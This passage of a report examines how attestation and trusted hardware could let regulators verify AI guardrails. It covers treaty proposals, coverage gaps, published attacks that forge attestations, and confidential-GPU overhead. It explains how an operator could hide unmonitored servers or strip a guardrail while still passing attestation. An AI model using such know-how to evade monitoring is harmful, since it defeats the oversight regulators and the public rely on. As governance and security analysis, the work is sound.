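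Both companies' designs therefore rely on customers to sort out the errors. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives", and reports that many customers wanted their own staff to do this. That is reasonable for a bank with a security department, but a small company may have nobody to do it. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing relevant content, but the customers with the most sensitive data may be the least able to share it. A law firm flagged over a client's confidential files could have to choose between breaking confidentiality and losing access to the model.

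The provider also cannot measure its software's false-alarm rate in the usual way, because its staff cannot read a sample of flagged conversations and label each one. They can test the software on public or invented examples, but these may differ from what banks and hospitals send. Otherwise, the provider depends on customers to report whether each flag was correct, and a customer who was misusing the model would report a false alarm.

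## Letting outsiders verify a provider's monitoring

A customer who relies on attestation can refuse to send data to a server that cannot be verified. For example, a patient's phone can send a question only after verifying the server, so every question sent reaches an attested machine. A regulator who wants to know whether a provider screens for ransomware is in a weaker position, because the prompts belong to other people, some of whom would prefer a machine with no guardrail.

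Several proposals would use attestation to let a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that monitoring takes place. The main difficulty is that attestation can prove what one machine is running but not what other machines are running.

### From a leased model to a research agenda

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 prototype, in which a borrower runs a leased model inside an Intel enclave, already used attestation this way. The model's owner, perhaps a government, checked evidence about the party running the machines. The institute thought similar tools could also show whether a training run had crossed a legal limit on computing power. It offered this as a reply to people who considered such limits unenforceable, or "enforceable only with intrusive surveillance". Few projects were using the new hardware for governance at the time,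 so the institute published its code for others to build on.

The lease has an advantage over later proposals. The borrower has only encrypted weights, which work only inside the enclave, so the owner can see how much the borrower uses that model. The owner learns nothing about any other models the borrower runs.

Research agendas addressed parts of the idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the question of how outsiders could verify audit results and output filters once a model is in use. It also notes that TEEs on AI accelerators were largely untested.

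The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an international conference, discusses output filters and hardware separately. It says that a company with a chatbot "may wish to filter the model's responses using an unsafe-text classifier". Under another heading, it says that hardware tools can "enable compute providers to know what is being run on their hardware", which would inform the operator rather than outsiders.

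A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) shifted the emphasis to outsiders. It describes attestations of "who is running what, where, and how much" that "regulators, auditors, or counterparties to international agreements" could rely on. Confidential computing now appears as a way to stop the operator from learning what a customer runs unless the customer shares an attestation. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, and the document calls such hardware an area of mutual interest. However, the passage begins "Given trusted hardware", so it assumes a trust that is much of the difficulty between rival governments.

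Both editions list making the hardware tools efficient and building them into data centres as an open engineering problem. For the filters, Casper and Mindermann want monitors that resist evasion and ways to identify risky users with few false alarms. The passage on filters doesn't mention attestation. Combining filters with attestation, so that an outsider could verify that a filter is flagging harmful outputs as they occur, would require solving both sets of problems.

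### A treaty built on private chat services

Gloria Z's post on TEEs and AI governance does combine them. It considers an international agreement to restrict superintelligent AI, in which each government has strong reasons to cheat and suspects the others of cheating. The post does not necessarily reflect the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

This approach is modeled on nuclear inspections, where governments declare facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI company would declare what its chips do, for example that a server ran model M on input X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the data. The verifier would have to establish that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the declared work follows the rules.

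The inference software would have to pass every prompt through access checks and safety classifiers, log metadata and the amount of computation used for each run, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. If the rules included an age limit, an outside company could check the user's identity and supply a zero-knowledge proof of age, so nobody would need to link a name to a conversation.

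The verifier would request an attestation much as the patient's phone does. It would need reviewed source code and an up-to-date list of hardware versions with known flaws. It would then learn which software handles the prompts and how much work that software has declared, but not what anyone asked. The verifier could be a government, but Gloria Z suggests that an outside group could also use the same check to show that a government is not misusing an AI service for surveillance.

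The post's case that the technology is ready rests largely on its existing commercial use. Large cloud companies already rent out confidential virtual machines, and Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have all published designs for private AI services based on them. These companies need to let strangers check their software without giving away trade secrets, and treaty verification would require the same. Many other hardware proposals require new chips, which take years to develop. Gloria Z hopes that governments could add a checklist to systems that companies have already built for profit.

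This is a good argument for ordinary regulation, where the likely cheater is a company trying to save money, but it is weaker for a treaty. As Gloria Z concedes, a company gains little by protecting its service against a national government, which might have physical access to the machines and influence over the chipmaker. Companies may also fail to maintain the checks, for example by not revoking old keys.

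Gloria Z worries most about the chipmakers' keys. Anyone who can certify a signing key can produce a valid attestation for any software, without owning a real chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust companies under US jurisdiction. Involving keys from several parties would spread the trust among them. Engineers could also derive a chip's identity from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, so the maker never has to install a key. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let rivals inspect the parts that matter for security, but not the factory that makes them.

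A commenter on the post thought that chips were easier to audit than software. Chips are expensive to fix after manufacture, so designers keep them simpler than Linux, the operating system that most of these services depend on. A law could also require chipmakers to show their designs to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. That would probably work within one country, but rival countries would need experts whom both sides trust.

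### How close attested inference is to use

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari estimated how soon regulators could use twenty mechanisms that apply when a model answers requests rather than during training. Ansari rated each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (roughly two to three years), requires R&D (five to ten years) or speculative. The ratings were based on academic papers and on company documentation from 22 May 2026 covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. When the sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

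Ansari classed fifteen mechanisms, including output filtering, as currently deployable, meaning only that a major company already has the underlying technology in production. Ansari classed attested inference as near-term. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and offers an attestation service, and Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, but neither Vertex AI nor Bedrock offered customers inference inside a TEE. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI, and none of the four companies made NVIDIA's confidential GPU features available through its model service. Ansari therefore attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

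The four companies are a narrow sample. WhatsApp's AI features and sol pbc's journaling app already check attestations on users' phones, so a regulator could study working examples today. The timing estimates are also uncertain. Ansari put zero-knowledge proofs of inference in the five-to-ten-year group, but two months later Sable and FlashProve were producing them for large models, though this still took many times more computation than running the model.

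*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion paper, is less optimistic and rates workload attestation on AI accelerators as requiring R&D before the evidence is good enough for governance. The ratings probably differ because a customer checking a service it has chosen needs less assurance than a government checking a rival.

Ansari's second set of ratings supports this reading. Ansari rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who serves it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Against a state that deploys models on its own machines, seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are rated inadequate and none is rated adequate. Attested inference is one of the three that keep some value, because a state cannot easily forge the signatures, although it might compromise the signing keys.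 Output filtering is inadequate even against a deployer with moderate resources, who can run the model elsewhere and turn the filter off.

The individual ratings are rough. They are based on the assumption that companies will have added attested inference to their services. Attested inference is also rated adequate against a deployer with moderate resources but not against one with few, which is hard to explain. The broad pattern is more believable. A filter depends on the deployer's cooperation, and a verifier can use attestation to detect when the deployer stops cooperating, provided the verifier knows which machines to check.

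### The machines that give no attestation

An attestation is evidence about one TEE. A regulator who wants to know how much of a provider's service has a guardrail needs to know the coverage:

coverage = model use that passes through the attested system ÷ all model use

Attestations and logs help a regulator count a provider's attested servers, but they contain no information about how many servers the provider owns in total. A provider with 100 attested servers might own 100 or 200, and the regulator would receive the same evidence in both cases.

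Counting the servers would not be enough because, as Gloria Z warns, an operator could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on an attested server. The first virtual machine could not report the second, since the hardware isolates them from each other.

The post gives an example with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The declarations appear to account for every GPU, but the operator secretly diverts 1 percent of the computation:

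0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

MIRI's draft treaty sets its strict limit at 10²⁴ operations. With 99 percent coverage, the operator would therefore cross it in about four months.

Even a much smaller gap matters for misuse. Training a powerful model takes an enormous amount of computation, so an inspector checking for it can tolerate a small amount being unaccounted for. But the three requests in the ransomware example would occupy one server for a few minutes at most. If a provider served a favoured customer from a single unattested machine, that customer could misuse the model all year while coverage stayed above 99.9 percent.

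Some gaps would exist even with an honest provider. According to Casper and Mindermann, AI companies use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and some of the most consequential uses never reach the public. A regulator who checked only the service offered to customers would miss these uses. The document proposes research into secure infrastructure that would let authorities see more of this use. That infrastructure would have to cover the company's own research machines, which staff constantly reconfigure.

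Models with public weights are a larger gap. Anyone can download one and run it at home, where, as Ansari notes, no provider or network can monitor it. Networks that split one request among many people's computers cause a similar problem, since each computer handles only a fragment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes governance through TEEs as viable for smaller models now, but notes that most hardware lacks full governance features built into the chip. An owner who doesn't want a guardrail can use ordinary hardware.

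### Registries, meters and inspections

Most suggestions for closing the gap start with chips, because few companies make them and large-scale AI cannot run without them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* discusses verifying where chips are, giving each one an identifier, and inspecting sites. Gloria Z adds several ways to find out what known chips are doing.

| Suggestion | What it could reveal | Main limit |
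|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips should be accounted for | It misses smuggled chips, and older ones unless somebody traces them |
| Site inspections | Chips that the operator has not declared | Inspectors need to know which buildings to visit |
| Power and network metering | A site that is busier than its declarations, or training presented as inference | The readings may be too coarse to show a small diversion |
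| Activity counters on the chip | How much computation each chip has done | Attackers can use the same counters to extract secrets from a TEE |
| Surprise memory tests | Whether the declared model is in the GPU's memory | The result applies only to that moment |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared task used the stated model and amount of computation | It cannot find tasks that nobody declared |

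A registry of chips would work well with attestation. Each chip signs with its own key, so a verifier could compare the attestations it receives with the registry and identify any missing chips. The operator would then have to explain why, say, 400 of its GPUs never report. The other measurements are still necessary because a registered chip that does report could spend part of its time on something else.

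In a surprise memory test, the verifier asks a GPU for a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. Only a GPU that already has the weights in its fast memory can answer in time, so an operator who has replaced the model, or filled the memory with another one, would fail. With recomputation, the verifier picks declared tasks at random and has a TEE repeat them, which keeps the prompts and weights private. This would expose an operator who had tried to hide spare capacity by overstating how much work a declared task took.

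The value of random checks depends on having a complete list. Suppose a registry correctly lists all 10,000 GPUs, 100 of which are doing undeclared work, and inspectors can examine 300 chosen at random without warning. Each of the 100 has a 97 percent chance of escaping the check, so the chance that all of them escape is about

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5 percent. Those are good odds for the inspectors. If the undeclared work takes place on one server with eight GPUs, the chance of missing it is about 0.97⁸, or 78 percent. If the server is in a building that isn't on the list, the inspectors will never find it this way, however many GPUs they examine.

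These figures also assume that inspectors can recognise undeclared work and that the operator has no time to stop it. Combining methods would help, because an operator would have to keep the power readings, counters and declarations consistent. Gloria Z still lists this among the problems with no settled design, even for a single data centre at a known location. Casper and Mindermann are similarly cautious about monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, noting that determined adversaries can circumvent most methods.

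The suggestions therefore suit a treaty on training better than a rule about guardrails. They might limit how much computation a government can hide, but they are unlikely to find one unmonitored server. A regulator concerned with misuse may get more from legal duties on providers, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for running models outside the attested system. Attestation would then serve as evidence that the declared part of the service follows the rules.

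### Who controls the monitor

One commenter on Gloria Z's post suggested a much stronger remedy. New GPUs would run only software that an authority had approved, much as iPhones run only apps Apple has approved. Nobody would then need to account for every chip's activity, because unapproved software would not start. But the authority would decide what everyone could do with an advanced chip.

Compulsory monitoring raises a milder version of the same concern. Suppose every AI service in a country has to run an attested guardrail that reports ransomware, and a later government adds a category for organising protests. The updated guardrail has a new measurement. Once the authority adds that measurement to the approved list, every machine passes attestation as before, and the hardware enforces the new rule as reliably as the old one.

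Commenters on the post thought something like this was bound to happen. One compared the proposal to online child-protection systems and argued that agencies that want to spy on everyone will exploit any monitoring that claims to preserve privacy. Another objected that companies had spent decades using the same kind of hardware to restrict what people can do with their own devices. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also acknowledges that governments or companies could misuse tools for verifying computation as surveillance tools.

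Gloria Z shares the fear and calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance "one of the worst failure modes", but argues that privacy and verification need not conflict. The rules can require every request to pass through access controls and safety filters, and an auditor can check that the software does this without having to collect anyone's conversations. A rule about how software handles data is less intrusive than a rule that lets officials read it. If the code and the approved list are public, anyone can also see when a new category is added.

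*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a technical limit on what an AI company can monitor. The company and its customer both sign a plan stating what the monitoring may look for. An open-source classifier in an attested TEE carries out the plan and evaluates only queries within it. The company receives the results, the customer keeps zero data retention, and neither side can widen the scope without the other's signature.

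The protocol guards against secret expansion of monitoring better than against open expansion. A bank could refuse to sign a plan that let an AI company search for its trading strategies, but not a plan that the law required. The bank's employees do not sign the plan, even though the classifier reads their messages. A narrow plan can also miss kinds of misuse that nobody foresaw. The protocol protects a customer from its provider, but people who fear their own government still need courts and legislatures to limit what the approved software may report.

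Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that no legal framework yet exists for requiring privacy-preserving attestation. The user, provider, data centre and chip company involved in a single request may also be in four different countries. Those countries' governments have to agree on whose list of approved software applies before anyone can verify the guardrail.

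## Known attacks on trusted hardware and what they undermine

Every check described so far relies on a chip that measures software correctly and keeps its signing key secret. Since late 2024, researchers have defeated these protections on server processors from Intel and AMD, sometimes with less than $200 of equipment. Some attacks only expose protected data, while others let an attacker alter the data or produce a false attestation that a user or regulator would accept.

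### Attacks that require physical access

Five of the attacks require physical access to the inside of the server, at least briefly, and are much cheaper than experts had assumed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but spent under $1,000 by buying it second-hand. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives a similar figure for WireTap. SecurityWeek puts the equipment for BadRAM at $10. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that attack costs less than 50 euros. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159, excluding labour and development.

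| Attack | Products | Equipment | What fell | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Secrecy and integrity | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity | Intel called it out of scope and pointed to an optional protection on newer chips |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The signing key | Intel called it out of scope |
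| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | The signing key on Intel, secrecy on AMD | Both called it out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX: secrecy, integrity and the measurement | The researchers informed both companies before publishing |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks extracted signing keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The TEE.fail researchers then signed a report containing nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected.

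TEE.fail also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, without requiring a key from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and their language-model application passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Measured software on the processor is supposed to link the GPU's evidence to the right machine, and the forged processor report removed that link. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated whether trust can extend consistently from an Intel TDX virtual machine to an H100 on Google's cloud. TEE.fail shows that this trust also depends on who has physical access to the server.

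DDRop requires control of the server's software and one short visit to the server to install a small device. The attacker can then work remotely. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. With TDX in its default mode, the researchers could read a victim's memory without changing the victim's attestation.

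TDX has a stronger optional mode that prevents this, but even in that mode an attacker can give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The stronger mode may be enough for a hospital that rents a server, because it protects patients' data. It does much less for a regulator, because a provider could remove its guardrail and still present the approved measurement.

### Attacks through software alone

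Three attacks published in 2026 require control of the server's software, which an operator already has, but no tampering with the server's memory. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor and hostile firmware, so it is meant to prevent attacks like these.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, use to derive their signing keys. Anyone who has this secret can forge an attestation report for any firmware version. Other researchers had already obtained it, but only through physical attacks. Part of Shen and Qin's attack exploits a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details, and AMD issued a notice about that part in May 2026.

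The other two became public in November. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it worked in all 1,000 attempts on a recent AMD processor. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's basic firmware, plus an attached device such as a graphics card. The researchers think two older processor generations may also be vulnerable but have not tested them.

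Skyfall breaks only secrecy and requires control of the hypervisor. Researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, which they had modified to make the key easier to capture. They say a real attacker could use a known technique instead of this modification. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also exposed decrypted copies of AMD's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

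Fixing known flaws has not prevented new ones from being found. Some of the Mior researchers had already defeated SEV-SNP's memory protections twice, with attacks called RMPocalypse and Fabricked, and Mior exploits a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not address. A review of TDX version 1.5 that Google published also found several new vulnerabilities in Intel's software.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen secret

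An attacker who steals a signing key can deceive every verifier that trusts the chip, so the harm is wider than when the attacker steals a question, which affects the patient who asked it.

In the toy example of measurement, the approved server reported 706 and the one with a doctored guardrail reported 235. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report of 706 on any computer, including one with no TEE. The phone's fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include it in the report before signing. The report passes every check, so the phone sends the question to a machine whose owner can read it.

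WireTap demonstrated that an attacker could use a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain system that uses Intel's enclaves, and receive a secret meant only for trusted machines. A service that releases the key to a model's weights would fail in the same way if it accepted a forged attestation. The diversion of attested connections described earlier adds to the danger, because the compromised machine can be anywhere.

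A verifier that accepts any genuine chip therefore depends on the least protected one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others. If the verifier accepts 100,000 chips, the chance that somebody has stolen at least one key is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

which is almost certain. If it accepts only 1,000 listed chips, the chance is

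1 − 0.9999¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in secure locations, and several blockchain projects are adopting this approach.

DDRop and Mior can produce false reports without revealing the signing key, so the attacker needs their own server to produce each report. This makes the attacks harder for an outsider to use widely, but a provider with its own data centre already has the servers.

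### How long a verifier stays exposed

If new firmware fixes a flaw, a verifier can protect itself by rejecting older versions. AMD makes this rule enforceable by tying its signing keys to the firmware version. The chip starts with its root secret, which corresponds to version 255, and hashes it repeatedly to produce a secret for each lower version:

secret(v − 1) = H(secret(v))

Firmware with version number v receives only secret(v). It can calculate the secrets for older versions, but not for newer ones, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash.

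Requiring newer firmware does not protect against Shen and Qin's attack, because an attacker who has extracted a chip's root secret can derive the secrets for every firmware version. A verifier would have to reject that chip, or all Milan processors if it could not tell which ones were compromised.

Even when a minimum-version rule works, it takes months to apply. AMD dates its firmware fix for Mior to 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the wider platform update only in December, about four months later. It planned to give them the Skyfall platform update in November. Server makers then have to release their own updates, and operators have to install them. Until that happens, a verifier has to either reject honest servers that haven't been updated or keep accepting vulnerable ones. An attacker may also have found a flaw before the researchers did, and AI systems that find vulnerabilities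 could make this more likely.

The chipmaker also has to revoke a stolen key by withdrawing its certificate, but somebody first has to discover the theft. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can leave no trace, and a thief can save a key for later use. Elod raised this problem on Intel's support forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. The theft could happen months or years before a company installs the processor, for example if the company buys it second-hand. Elod asked how long Intel would take to reject a compromised key, and whether a physical audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough.

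One precaution is to reset the processor when it arrives. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel's factory reset gives the processor a new platform identity, so ownership certificates issued for the old identity no longer match. *TEE Anchor* notes that revocation through a chipmaker can be slow, and lets the organisation that manages a machine publish its own list of withdrawn machines. Neither measure protects an app that fails to check for revocation, and sol pbc's app does not yet check AMD's revocation list.

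There may be no safe version to require against the recent physical attacks. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so a server can have every available patch and remain vulnerable to TEE.fail for as long as it is in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel replaced the stronger encryption of its earlier consumer chips with a weaker form to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel has discontinued the stronger version, partly because of its effect on performance.

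### Whether the owner counts as an attacker

Intel (2025) says its memory encryption is not meant to prevent these physical attacks, and that it stated this limit in 2021. It therefore did not plan to add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities. AMD takes the same position on TEE.fail and, according to the Ritual employee's post, planned no firmware updates. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, which the attestation does not show.

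De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud company. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also criticises "exaggerated promises" by companies that use the technology. The vendors disclosed the exclusion, but a customer who had read only that the operator could not see their data would reasonably have expected more protection.

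The exclusion is tolerable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears a hacker abroad. According to the post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A remote hacker cannot get past these to install a device. The hospital still has to trust the technicians who work inside, because DDRop takes only minutes to install.

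A regulator checking an AI company's own servers has no such protection, because the guards work for the company. The company could afford the equipment, and because it also controls the hypervisor and firmware, it could use the software attacks too.

The company would still have to keep the fraud secret. Engineers would have to obtain the equipment, attack the machines and maintain the false attestations, and any of them could tell the regulator. The post makes a similar point about large cloud companies. Attestation can therefore deter some cheating even by an owner, whose executives could not plausibly call a forged report an oversight. The deterrent is weaker if the owner is a government, which may be able to punish staff for revealing the fraud.

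### Guarded sites and outside custody

One response is to prove that a machine is somewhere outsiders cannot reach. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner sign a certificate for each machine, and AMD offers cloud companies signing keys that identify them as the operator. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar method that works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to a check of an Intel processor.

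The Ritual employee found that attestations from Microsoft and Amazon already identified the operator, but those from Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines did not. Someone could therefore run Google's published firmware outside Google's data centers and produce attestations that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

The threat model in *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A regulator could therefore learn from a valid certificate only that an AI company has custody of the hardware it might want to attack.

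Tamper-evident seals could give the regulator more independent evidence. An inspector would seal each server and return later to check the seal for damage. But if a company opened a server the day after a monthly inspection, the inspector would not find out for about four weeks. A seal also cannot show tampering that took place before the inspector applied it.

Tamper-resistant hardware would be better. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is doing this, but the work appears to concern its Versal chips, not the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. The post also describes a research effort to develop open TEE hardware, where the signing component alone is a four-year programme.

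A regulator could instead require a third party to guard the building that houses the machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, is developing part of what this would need. Its members verify which provider holds a particular chip, and a majority must approve each addition to a shared registry. So far, the scheme relies on human witnesses, and continuous monitoring is planned but not yet running.

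Third-party custody is the strongest of these responses when the company that owns the machines is under suspicion, because the company could not open them alone. However, it would have to let outsiders control access to hardware holding its most valuable models, and someone would have to supervise every repair. The custodian could also be bribed. If the company still managed the servers remotely, it might be able to use attacks such as Mior, so the regulator would also need to require that updates be installed promptly.

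Mixing hardware from several vendors strengthens proof but weakens secrecy. Suppose that three operators run the same calculation on three makers' chips, and that each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. If the verifier accepts only a result on which all three agree, the chance that an attacker controls every copy is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But if all three systems hold the same secret, the chance that at least one exposes it is

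1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

or 27 percent. A guardrail that reads private conversations needs both proof and secrecy, so adding vendors would solve one problem by worsening the other. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD. Splitting the data so that no operator sees all of it would restore secrecy, but it would make the calculation much slower.

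### Chipmakers and host countries

None of these responses removes the need to trust the chipmaker. *TEE Anchor* notes that the chipmaker knows either a chip's signing key or the secret used to derive it. AMD also manages the starting secrets for the special keys it offers cloud companies.

A government might be able to demand these secrets legally. In the post, the Ritual employee cites national security letters, which US agencies use to demand records and which can forbid the recipient from telling anyone. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. It is unclear whether a demand for records could extend to signing keys, and the employee acknowledges that this part of the argument is speculative.

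A government would need both the keys and access to the operator's systems or network to read a customer's data, but it might need only a signing key to fake a guardrail's attestation. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines, describing a narrower purpose for the technology: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That would still benefit a company's customers, but it is not enough for a treaty between rivals.

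The government of the country that hosts the machines has another advantage, because it may be able to order the operator to let it into the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the ways an attacker could install their device. If a data centre in the United States uses American chips, the American government has legal power over both the operator and the chipmaker. If a data centre in China uses the same chips, the Chinese government could gain access to the hardware, while the American government could try to obtain keys that would let it impersonate those machines.

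Spreading the machines across several countries helps if each country repeats the same calculation and the verifier compares the results. It does not keep prompts secret if every site handles them in full, because a government that compromises one site can read them all. Rival governments could place the machines in a neutral country, but they would still have to agree on who guards the building and whose chips to use.

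## Running the largest models inside trusted hardware

Even if trusted hardware withstood every known attack, it could safeguard only models that run inside it. Most of the prototypes described so far used models small enough for one chip. A frontier model needs many chips that constantly exchange data, and whoever runs the machines could read prompts or weights from any unprotected link between the chips.

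### Why one model needs many chips

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and the provider has compressed each weight to 4 bits, which is half a byte. The weights then take up

2 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 10¹² bytes, or about 1 TB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the provider needs at least 13 of them to hold a 1,000 GB model. That leaves only 40 GB for everything else, mainly the intermediate results the model keeps for each conversation in progress. These grow with the length of the conversation and the number of users, so a real service would need more GPUs.

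Newer GPUs have more memory. The B200 figure below comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), and the Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA.

| GPU | Memory | Fewest GPUs at 4 bits per weight | Fewest GPUs at 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | 80 GB | 13 | 25 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 183 GB usable | 6 | 11 |
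| Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 7 |

A typical server holds eight GPUs, so thirteen H100s would occupy two servers. Some of the model's data would have to cross the network between them.

Providers can divide a model across GPUs in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which must combine their partial results at every layer before any can continue. Some models contain specialised blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the ones it needs. Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different GPUs, so each GPU only passes its results to the next. The choice of method affects how much data the GPUs exchange, and therefore how much they have to encrypt.

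### The route between the processor and the GPU

An H100 GPU in confidential mode cannot read the processor's protected memory directly. To send a prompt, software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts it and places the encrypted copy in a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it inside the chip. The answer returns by the same route. The processor also encrypts the commands that specify what the GPU calculates next.

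The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost its normal speed, so most of the overhead comes from moving data into and out of the GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured overhead below 7 percent for most typical queries, and nearly zero for larger models and longer texts. The lead authors work at Phala Network, which offers computing inside TEEs.

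*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The output of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15.0 percent. The output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, fell from 994 to 820, or 17.5 percent. The paper reports these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the lower speed measured with confidential computing on.

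The larger model lost more here, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues did not measure how the time was spent, so this explanation is a guess.

They also report that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token in confidential mode. This increase mostly reflects a longer queue. The test sent requests several times faster than the GPU could answer them, so the average wait was more than four minutes even in normal mode. A provider would learn more from the test in which the researchers gradually raised the number of simultaneous requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at 32 requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal mode. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity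 as a starting point.

### Why long computations lose less

Asad and Grunseid identified the causes of the overhead on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but they ran each test on the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and they also published unfavorable results.

They found that sending a command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, or about 12 microseconds more. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a new round of commands. For each round,

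added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, Qwen3.5-9B ran on one GPU with vLLM, a popular program for running models, and handled eight requests at once. Each round took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. About 185 commands, at 12 microseconds each, account for nearly all of the 2.28-millisecond difference.

This delay stays the same even if the GPU takes much longer to run each command. If a round with the same 185 commands lasted 45 milliseconds, the added 2.2 milliseconds would lengthen it by about 5 percent instead of by half. Rounds last longer when the model is larger or answers more users at once, so the percentage overhead usually falls as computations get bigger, at least on a single GPU.

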